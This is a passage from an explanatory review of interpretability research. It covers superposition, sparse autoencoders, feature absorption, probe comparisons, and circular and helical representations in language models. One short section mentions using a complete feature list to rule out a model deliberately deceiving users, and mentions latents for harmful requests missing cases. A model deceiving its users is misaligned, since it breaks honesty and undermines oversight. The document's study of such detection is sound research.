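Basis pursuit fails in this example if features can be negative. Setting t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1). Its absolute values add up to 1 instead of 2, so basis pursuit would return it instead of the correct answer. The classical guarantee rules out such cases by requiring A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse list, a condition called *restricted isometry*. The difference between two lists with k nonzero values each has at most 2k nonzero values. If A roughly preserves the length of that difference,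 two different lists can't produce the same activation vector. In the triangle, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) differ by (1, 1, 1), which A turns into zero.

### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto and colleagues. An overlapping feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it to within a stated share of its variance, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder can. The twelve months in the word-count experiment are in linear superposition.

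Whether superposition is linear depends on how features occur as well as on their vectors. If each feature in the triangle is independently present in 10% of texts, and the decoder may miss at most 5% of the variance, the features are in nonlinear superposition. But if every text has exactly one of the three features, multiplying each dot product by 2/3 and adding 1/3 gives each feature's exact value, so the features are in linear superposition even though their vectors are the same.

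A feature that a linear probe misses may therefore be in nonlinear superposition, and later layers may still be able to use it.

### How a network computes with overlapping features

The next layer of a network only needs to compute particular new features from the old ones. It doesn't run basis pursuit, and it doesn't need to recover every old feature. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network could compute new features with too few neurons to give each feature its own. They trained it to output the absolute value of each feature, with values now between −1 and 1. The simplest solution uses two neurons per feature, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

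"Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Forty neurons are enough for only 20 features if each feature gets two. Each neuron represented one feature when features were often active, but when features were rare enough, neurons represented mixtures of them, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

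In one of these networks, Elhage and colleagues found a pattern they call *asymmetric superposition*. In their illustration, a neuron computes h = ReLU(2z_1 − ½z_2), then adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second:

1. If z_2 is −1 and z_1 is 0, h is 0.5. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives 0.25 when it should receive nothing.
2. If z_1 is 1 and z_2 is 0, h is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive nothing.
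3. Another neuron responds to positive values of z_1 and subtracts at least 4 from the second output in this case. The total is then zero or negative, and the output ReLU turns it into zero.

With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, the false output would have been 1 in both cases. The unequal weights shrink one error to 0.25 and make the other so one-sided that a single extra neuron can cancel it. The network still makes errors when both features are active. For example, if both are 1, the subtraction in step 3 also cancels the correct value of the second output.

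Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would conclude it had a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in language models often look like this.

### How much a layer can compute

Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a network that detects every pair of yes-or-no features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Shi and colleagues describe how it works:

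1. Each neuron has a weight of 1 for a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its features are present.
2. To detect a French question, one averages the neurons connected to both French and questions. If only these two features are present, every one of those neurons outputs 1.
3. Other pairs activate some of the same neurons. If each neuron is connected to 10% of features, a French text about dogs activates about 10% of them, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0.

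The errors stay small if few features are active at once. The number of neurons needed grows with the number of features, m, as (log m)^8 if each input feature has its own dimension, and roughly as √m if the input features are in superposition. These results describe growth for very large m and don't give practical sizes. For example, (log_2 m)^8 is about 25 billion for a million features.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit for a different task, in which a single architecture must be able to compute a list of m′ pairs in any order, with the weights determining the order. There are m′! orderings, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold about m′ log m′ bits. A fixed number of d × d matrices has about d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m′ can't grow faster than d²/log d. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially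 with d when the number of active features is fixed. Adler and Shavit's limit doesn't contradict the design of Hänni and colleagues, whose network always computes the same set of pairs.

These results show what a network could do with suitable weights, but training might not find those weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the setup had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the task. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

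Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, a network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The choice of loss can therefore affect whether training leads to computation in superposition.

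Hänni and colleagues also proved that even a suitable random layer makes the combination of any two features linearly readable. If a probe detects French questions in a wide layer, the combination of "French" and "question" may be a by-product that the network never uses.

### Dictionary learning

Basis pursuit requires knowing the representation vectors, but in a trained network researchers have only the activations. *Dictionary learning* is the problem of estimating both the vectors and the feature values from those activations. It is the same problem as the sparse coding that Arora and colleagues applied to word embeddings. The set of estimated vectors is called a dictionary.

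Without a sparsity requirement, the activations would not determine A and z. For any invertible matrix M, replacing A with AM and z with M⁻¹z gives the same activations. Requiring sparsity rules out most choices of M, because they turn a few nonzero feature values into many.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a dictionary by gradient descent. Shi and colleagues call its feature values *latents*, because it's an open question whether they match the network's own features. A basic SAE works as follows:

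1. An encoder computes each latent from the activation vector f as z_i = ReLU(b_i · f + β_i). There are usually many more latents than dimensions.
2. A decoder reconstructs the activation vector as f̂ = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + ... + c, where each a_i has length 1 and c is a constant vector.
3. The loss is |f − f̂|² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + ...). The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards sparsity.
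4. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to reduce the average loss over a large set of activations, often from hundreds of millions of tokens.

Here b_i and a_i are the SAE's estimates of the probe and representation vectors. Researchers choose the number of latents and the weight λ in advance.

The sparsity penalty also makes the latents too small. If the correct value of a single active latent is z, the loss (z − ẑ)² + λẑ is lowest at ẑ = z − λ/2. Later designs avoid this bias. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above the threshold unchanged.

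### Why a one-layer encoder falls short

An SAE's encoder takes dot products and applies a simple function once, which is less than full sparse recovery requires. For the French question in the triangle, one such pass with the original probes gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). An iterative method then computes the activation vector that these values would produce and subtracts it from f. Applying the probes to the remainder gives 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. Adding these to the first estimate and applying the ReLU again gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), and the next round gives (0.875, 0.875, 0). Each round halves the error. ISTA, a standard algorithm, works this way but also subtracts a small amount in each round to favour sparse answers.

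Better encoder weights can't fully make up for the missing rounds. In the triangle, the French latent should be 1 for French alone, French with a question, and French with dogs. The activation vectors for these three cases lie in a plane but not on a line. Any weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant that equals 1 at all three points therefore equals 1 everywhere in the plane, including for texts that aren't in French. So a single latent can detect French with a threshold, but its value can't also be correct in every case.

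Vompa argues that standard SAEs are subject to the limits on linear readouts. Earlier work proved that transformers, which have many layers, can implement iterative recovery, so language models could store features more densely than a standard SAE can read. Vompa proposes an SAE that refines its estimate over several rounds, and cites another, MP-SAE, that finds features one at a time and subtracts each before looking for the next. Subtracting features one by one suits language models, where a few features are much stronger than the rest. The choice of method matters less in vision models, whose feature strengths are more even.

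Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) defend the simple encoder. They argue that if recovering a feature takes an iterative algorithm, the network itself might not be able to use that feature, since its next layer also computes weighted sums and applies a simple function. Shi and colleagues report that this argument is untested. The argument is most convincing for features that the next layer uses, because a network could carry out the rounds of recovery over several layers.

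Experiments with known features suggest that a stronger encoder isn't enough to recover them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. SAEs that used matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, reconstructed these activations well but recovered the true features poorly, because they used the overlap between true directions to improve the reconstruction.

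In another test, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) measured how well individual latents identified the state of the board in a chess-playing transformer. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1, while linear probes scored 0.98. The SAEs probably scored lower because training them to reconstruct activations sparsely didn't lead them to the right directions. The encoder's form doesn't explain most of the gap, since a latent can make the same yes-or-no decisions as a linear probe with a threshold.

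### What sparse autoencoders find in large models

SAEs have been scaled up to large language models. Shi and colleagues cite one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and another for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, about 12 million of which ever became active. Google's Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and producing it took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. According to its release, many latents probably overlap, and even 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

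Many latents have a clear description, such as a topic or a type of code. In *automated interpretability*, a language model uses a latent's description to predict when it will be active. In the earlier comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, trained SAEs scored 0.90 on this test, and controls with random or nearly random directions scored 0.87. On a test of editing facts in a model, the trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the controls scored 0.73.

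People can find patterns even in random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated a coordinate of BERT, an older language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets of sentences. A plausible description of a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

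The random controls don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because the controls' biases and some of their weights were still trained, and other tests do separate them from fully trained SAEs. Makelov and colleagues (2025) used a task in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. When only a few latents could be edited, an SAE with a frozen random decoder was much worse than a fully trained one at changing the answer as intended. In the chess test, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised transformer scored only 0.11.

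Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but learned directions close to only three of the true ones. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in a similar setting, so an SAE's design can matter a great deal.

### Splitting and absorption

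The loss sometimes favours the wrong features. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters, so there were only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The loss can therefore reward splitting a feature even if the network doesn't distinguish between the parts.

Chanin and colleagues found a related problem that they call *absorption*. Gemma-2-2B has a latent that activates on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A more specific latent for "short" represents the first letter instead. When the researchers removed the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits (the scores a model gives to possible outputs). Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

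A small example shows why training can produce this. Let a_1 represent "begins with S" and a_2 represent "the word is *short*", with the two vectors at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is a_1 + a_2, and for other S words it is a_1.

| | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors | Latents for "short" | Latents for other S words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | a_1, a_2 | a_1, a_2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
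| Absorption | a_1 − a_2, a_2 | a_1, a_1 + a_2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both versions reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. But absorption needs only one active latent for "short", so its sparsity penalty is lower. (If decoder vectors must have length 1, the second latent has to be √2 instead of 1, which is still lower than the original total of 2.)

Absorption is hard to notice because the S latent is active only on S words. Someone who used it to detect S words would miss some of them, and wouldn't discover this by looking at examples of its strongest activations. A latent for harmful requests could miss some of those requests in the same way.

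Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 35%, and the rates rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. These figures cover only first-letter features and depend on thresholds the researchers chose. *Matryoshka SAEs* reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the later, more specialised latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this cut the rate from 49% to 5%, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. The method imposes a hierarchy on the latents that may differ from the one the network uses.

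### Different training runs

If an SAE found a network's true features, training it again from different random weights should give the same latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each. In the first SAE, 94% of the latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the second. This is encouraging, but a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two latents.

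The training objective affects whether SAEs learn the same latents in different runs. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve a model's output instead of its activations, and different runs learned different latents. The latents became stable across runs when the objective also included reconstructing the activations in later layers.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but as a group they occupy similar subspaces in each run. Shi and colleagues explain that these latents may represent the same information along different directions in each run. In that case, a researcher could trust the subspace without trusting the description of each latent in it.

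### Comparisons with linear probes

An SAE should make features easier to detect if it separates them better than the raw activations do. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing probes on SAE latents with logistic regression on the original activations. They used four situations where a good set of features might help: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes did worse on average in all four. They did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve the results.

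Wu and colleagues (2025) also compared SAEs with simpler methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and differences of means. The SAEs were not competitive at steering models or detecting concepts.

These comparisons matter to researchers who already know which feature to look for and have labelled examples. An SAE needs no labels, so it can also turn up candidate features that nobody thought to look for, an ability these tests don't measure. Researchers still need to check these candidates, and once they know what one represents, a linear probe may detect it better than the SAE does.

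Some of the tests are also unreliable. Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE evaluations. An ideal dictionary with the exact values of 4,096 true features scored worse than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on a measure of how well an SAE separates correlated concepts. Only seven of 34 versions of the measures distinguished similar SAEs more reliably than chance.

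### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues were interested in superposition largely because it makes it hard to list all of a model's features. Testing a model's behaviour covers only the inputs people try. A complete list of features might support claims about every input, such as that a model will never deliberately deceive its users. It could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

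Such a claim would have to rule out deception features in particular computations, such as those that determine what the model tells its user. Finding a deception feature somewhere in the model would not be alarming in itself, because a model that understands the world should be able to represent deception. The claim could be false if the search missed even one feature.

Without superposition, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. Superposition makes this harder because removing one direction also removes parts of other features. Elhage and colleagues describe three ways around this problem.

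One approach is to train models without superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition, but the loss rises because the network represents fewer features. The increase could be large for a language model, which may have many rare features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that *mixture-of-experts* models might reduce this increase. These models activate only some groups of neurons on each input, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation and may rely less on sharing neurons between features. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. In a related experiment, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections fixed. This made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, although splitting them at random worked almost as well.

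Another way is to leave the model as it is and find the directions afterwards, as SAEs try to do. This doesn't harm the model's performance, but current dictionaries are far from complete. The largest SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues estimated that about 19% would remain unexplained however many latents an SAE had. They extrapolated this figure from the SAE sizes they measured, and it may not apply to other methods.

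The unexplained share of variance is also a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour an SAE misses. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with a group of 593 latents around one high-variance direction, although changing that direction barely affected the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output and later activations used two latents for it. An SAE could also reconstruct activations well but omit a rare feature that matters for safety, because such a feature might contribute very little variance.

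The last option is to combine the two approaches by training a model with less superposition and then finding the remaining overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues expect a small reduction in superposition to barely raise the loss, because if training has found the best amount, the loss is flat around that point. They also think a model with no superposition would be useful even if it performed poorly, because researchers would know its features and could use them to study superposition in ordinary models.

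## Features that need more than one direction

In the cases so far, a dot product failed to read a feature because other features overlapped with it. It can also fail because the feature doesn't correspond to a single direction. The days of the week, for example, may be spread across a plane, and a probe along one line in that plane would confuse some of them even if no other feature were active.

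### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle, with Monday as day 0 and day i at the angle 2πi/7. The vector for each day is then (cos(2πi/7), sin(2πi/7)). Two linear probes, one for each coordinate, together identify the day. The cosine probe can't do so alone, because the cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday.

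No other direction puts the days in order either. Along any line, the readings rise on one side of the circle and fall on the other, so at most five consecutive days can have increasing readings. A probe can still detect one particular day. Along Monday's vector, the reading is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday.

A single direction is also not enough for steering. Each step from one day to the next points 51 degrees away from the step before it, and the seven steps add up to zero, so no fixed vector can represent "one day later" in the way that one can represent "male to female".

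### When a plane counts as one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such circles in language models. They first needed a way to tell a feature that really takes up a plane from two ordinary features that a researcher has plotted together. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

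- **Separable.** The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- **Mixture.** The parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature that can't be split in either way is *irreducible*. The circle of days isn't separable, because each coordinate limits the other. If the cosine is 1, for example, the sine must be 0. It is less clear whether the circle is a mixture, since a line can pass through two of the seven points. Engels and colleagues measure both conditions by degree. For separability, they measure how much information one coordinate gives about the other, using the rotation that makes this amount smallest. For mixtures, they measure the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

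Engels and colleagues searched for candidates with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is likely to represent a circular feature, such as the days of the week, with many latents spread around the circle. With only a few decoder vectors in the plane, most points would need two active latents. With a latent for each day, one is enough, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar decoder vectors and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The days, months and years each lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

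The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the whole shape was more like a cone. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. There may not be many, most may need more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.

### Whether models use the circles

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would achieve, even though it also has the circles.

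A further experiment in Mistral and Llama replaced the model's point on the circle with the point for a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day or month. The circle therefore carries nearly all the information the task needs in those layers, although the model may normally use other information as well.

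The plane that the SAE found without labels in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted to the weekday task. Intervening with the SAE's plane lowered the score of the original answer relative to the new one to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane. The SAE's plane transferred better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03.

Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. Positions between the seven points are meaningful too, since in a late layer "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday.

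### Addition on a helix

A circle suits days because they repeat, but numbers both repeat and grow. Their last digit repeats every ten steps, for example. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation vector for a number n as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the weights

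n, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this shape, with its four circles, a generalised helix.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes that the models add numbers by adding angles, a method that earlier work on small networks called the *Clock* algorithm. For 27 + 15, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252 and 180 degrees. They add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the angle for a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 54 degrees, which add up to 151.2 degrees, the angle for 42. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so the shorter periods help to tell them apart.

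Adding the vectors for two angles doesn't give the vector for their sum, because the cosine of x + y is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which contains products that a linear function can't compute. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt. Nonlinear blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

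To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the first number changed, then inserted the fitted vector for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the original problem's answer, at the layer where the effect was largest. It compares the helix fit with the real activation vector, that vector's first nine principal components, and a fit using the first nine powers of n.

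| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine components | Nine powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n + another number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| n − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| n ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| n × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the fit's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For division and multiplication, the nine components did better than the helix, which suggests that number vectors contain structure the helix doesn't capture.

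The evidence that models represent numbers on a helix is stronger than the evidence that they use the full Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the algorithm's steps only in GPT-J. For the other two models, they inferred it mainly from finding a helix for the sum at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues earlier argued that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics in individual neurons instead of a single algorithm.

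The helix also doesn't fit the pattern of counterexamples coming from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list it among those counterexamples, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found it in GPT-J's activations right after the first layer.

### Curves for continuous features

Circles and helices are examples of *manifolds*, smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general account of how such a shape relates to the feature it represents. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. An ordinary presence-or-absence feature has a single value. The values of "year" lie on a line, and those of "date" lie on a circle. The activation vector is a sum with one term for each feature present. Each term is the feature's strength times a vector of length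 1 that depends on the feature's value.

If each value has its own vector and nearby values have nearby vectors, the vectors trace a shape with the same connections as the set of values. A line of values becomes a curve, and a circle of values becomes a loop. Modell and colleagues add one assumption, that the cosine similarity between the vectors for two nearby values depends only on the distance between the values and falls as it grows. Lengths along the curve then match distances between values:

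1. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart.
2. For two values a short distance t apart, c is about 1 − κt² for some constant κ, so the vectors are about √(2κ) t apart.
3. Adding up many short steps, the distance along the curve is √(2κ) times the distance between the values.

When a feature's values lie along a curve in the activations, the straight-line distance between two values can't replace the distance along the curve. On a circle of dates, for example, the straight line from January to July passes through the middle, where no date lies.

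These curves often bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. In Mistral 7B, the circles for days and months also wave up and down along a third component. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending lets the next layer read more functions of the value with a dot product. If a layer stores a value z between 0 and 1 only along a straight line, every probe's reading either rises or falls with z. If it also stores z² along another direction, a probe can compute z − z², which is highest in the middle of the range. A unit could use this to detect years around 1950.

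Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the vectors for twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had extracted from GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues adopted the scale after evenly spaced years had failed the test, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

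They also examined text embeddings from OpenAI. The embeddings of dates formed a loop whose distances matched the calendar (a correlation of 0.97), and those of colours followed the colour wheel more loosely. For these embeddings, the match appeared only after they reduced the vectors to a few principal components, and the components they left out often had clear structure of their own.

Modell and colleagues conjecture that SAEs place latents along these curves, and that this explains much of the observed feature splitting. In that case, a list of latents for 1950, 1951 and so on would describe pieces of one feature without recording how they fit together. Modell and colleagues suggest learning the map from values to points on the curve, so that a researcher could steer the model by moving its activations along the curve.

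### Storing a sequence by size

In all these cases, a few linear probes together can recover the feature. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that linear probes couldn't read. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation vector as they go, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30. In the smallest networks, each token had its own direction, which stayed the same in every position, and the size of the token's vector marked its position. The researchers call this an *onion* representation because the network has to peel it layer by layer.

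For example, suppose the tokens are "red", "green" and "blue", with vectors of length 1 at right angles. A network might scale the first token by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The sequence "green, red, blue" then becomes

green + 0.4 red + 0.16 blue.

To repeat the sequence, the network first outputs green, the token with the largest component. It receives this output as its next input and uses it to remove green from the activation vector. Red now has the largest component, so the network outputs red, removes it, and finally outputs blue.

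A linear probe can't detect whether the second token is red. When it is, the component along red is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56, depending on the other tokens. When it isn't, the component is 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16. No threshold separates the two sets, because 1 and 1.16 lie between 0.56 and 1.4. Including the green and blue components in the probe doesn't help.

Csordás and colleagues tried to change stored tokens to test three accounts of how the trained networks represent them. For the first, they looked for a separate subspace for each position, and for the second, a subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions. For the third, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

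| Dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the networks with 64 dimensions, probes that removed one token at a time successfully decoded the sequence. Linear probes failed, as did nonlinear probes built to decode the whole sequence at once.

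An onion representation saves space, since a separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would take 270 directions. The feedback that makes peeling possible also helps explain why networks learn onions, because networks of the same small size learned linear codes when they didn't receive their own outputs as inputs.

An onion violates some versions of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) but not others. The activation vector in the example is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position, so linear representation holds. Linear accessibility fails because the vectors for "red first" and "red second" point in the same direction. Olah's scaling requirement also fails, because multiplying the vector for "red first" by 0.4 moves red to second place instead of making the feature weaker.

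These were small networks on a simple task, and an onion only gives access to the tokens in sequence. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers but didn't test this. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a more conventional code for order in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. When a prompt lists several facts and then asks about one, the activations at the end of the question indicate that fact's position in the list. Zhou averaged the difference in activations between questions about the first and second facts, and found nearly the same difference for new names, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.93. Adding such vectors to the activations for prompts with four new facts made the model answer from the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 36% for Llama. Random vectors almost never did. The experiment shows that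 large models can represent order by adding vectors, though it concerns how they represent which fact a question refers to rather than how they store the list.

### Whether these cases refute the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues list the circles, helix and onion as counterexamples to the LRH. These shapes do contradict a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature has one direction of its own, but many defenders, including Olah, no longer hold that form. The revised hypothesis of Engels and colleagues still describes an activation vector as a sum of sparse features in nearly orthogonal subspaces, but lets each feature have several dimensions. They agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane, so part of the dispute is about what "linear" means.

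Another defence counts each point on the circle as a separate feature, so that Monday and Tuesday each have their own direction. In the word-count experiment of Prieto and colleagues, each month was a separate feature, and the months still formed a circle. They conclude that a circle of months doesn't necessarily undermine either the one-dimensional form of the hypothesis or Olah's version.

As a general defence, however, it is too permissive, because it would count any arrangement of seven points as linear, whether a circle, a helix or a random scatter. If exactly one of the seven days is active, any seven vectors satisfy f = Az, since each day's vector can be a column of A. The description also omits the order of the days and the equal steps between them, which make the circle useful for arithmetic. And a continuous feature such as time would need infinitely many separate features.

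Critics object to this kind of flexibility. In the comments on Smith's post, someone who appears to be Smith replies that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of linear directions counts as evidence against the strong hypothesis. The commenter adds that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and calls this "a common move". Allowing features to have several dimensions carries a similar risk. Without a limit on the number of dimensions, a single feature could fill the whole layer, and no activations could contradict the hypothesis.

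Lee and colleagues propose choosing the feature before running the test, which removes much of the flexibility. If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, a linear probe can read the cosine of a day's angle but not the day's number from 0 to 6. Researchers can test for either feature without agreeing on whether the circle as a whole is "linear".

### Presence and value

Scaling raises a further problem, even for features that a single probe can read. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, which a linear probe can read.

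Presence-coding and value-coding features can both form a circle. Presence-coding features do so when they are correlated and the network has to compress them. When value-coding features form a circle, it is because the values themselves lie on one, so the shape appears even without correlations or superposition. To show this, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks in which no pair of inputs appeared more than once. In one, the network added numbers modulo 113. In the other, it predicted in which of eight compass directions one US city lay from another.

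The network for the map task was never given coordinates, but it learned a map. Linear probes trained on some cities explained an average of 98% of the variance in the coordinates of others (R² = 0.98). When the researchers kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the rest of each city's or number's vector with its mean, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the map task and from 100% to 94% on addition. Removing only the value-coding directions cut accuracy to 22% on the map task and 3% on addition.

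Prieto and colleagues think value coding may conflict with strict linearity, because scaling up a value gives a different value instead of a more intense version of the same one. For example, doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

Treating the circle as one two-dimensional feature solves this problem if the network uses only the angle. Doubling both the cosine and the sine leaves the angle unchanged, so the length of the vector can represent intensity. This fits the cone that Engels and colleagues observed. The same approach doesn't help with latitude, because doubling 30 degrees gives 60 degrees, which is a different place.

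A network could restore scaling by storing a latitude v at intensity s as the pair (s, sv). Doubling the pair doubles the intensity but leaves the ratio of the two entries, and so the latitude, unchanged. But to recover v, the next layer would have to divide one entry by the other, which no dot product can do. If every feature scales with its intensity, a linear probe can read the value only when the intensity is fixed.

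A feature may also combine both kinds of coding. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the vector for a city could indicate that the city is present and include a component for its coordinates. The months in a language model could be similar. Correlations in text may be enough to arrange them in a circle, but Mistral also uses their angles to answer calendar questions.
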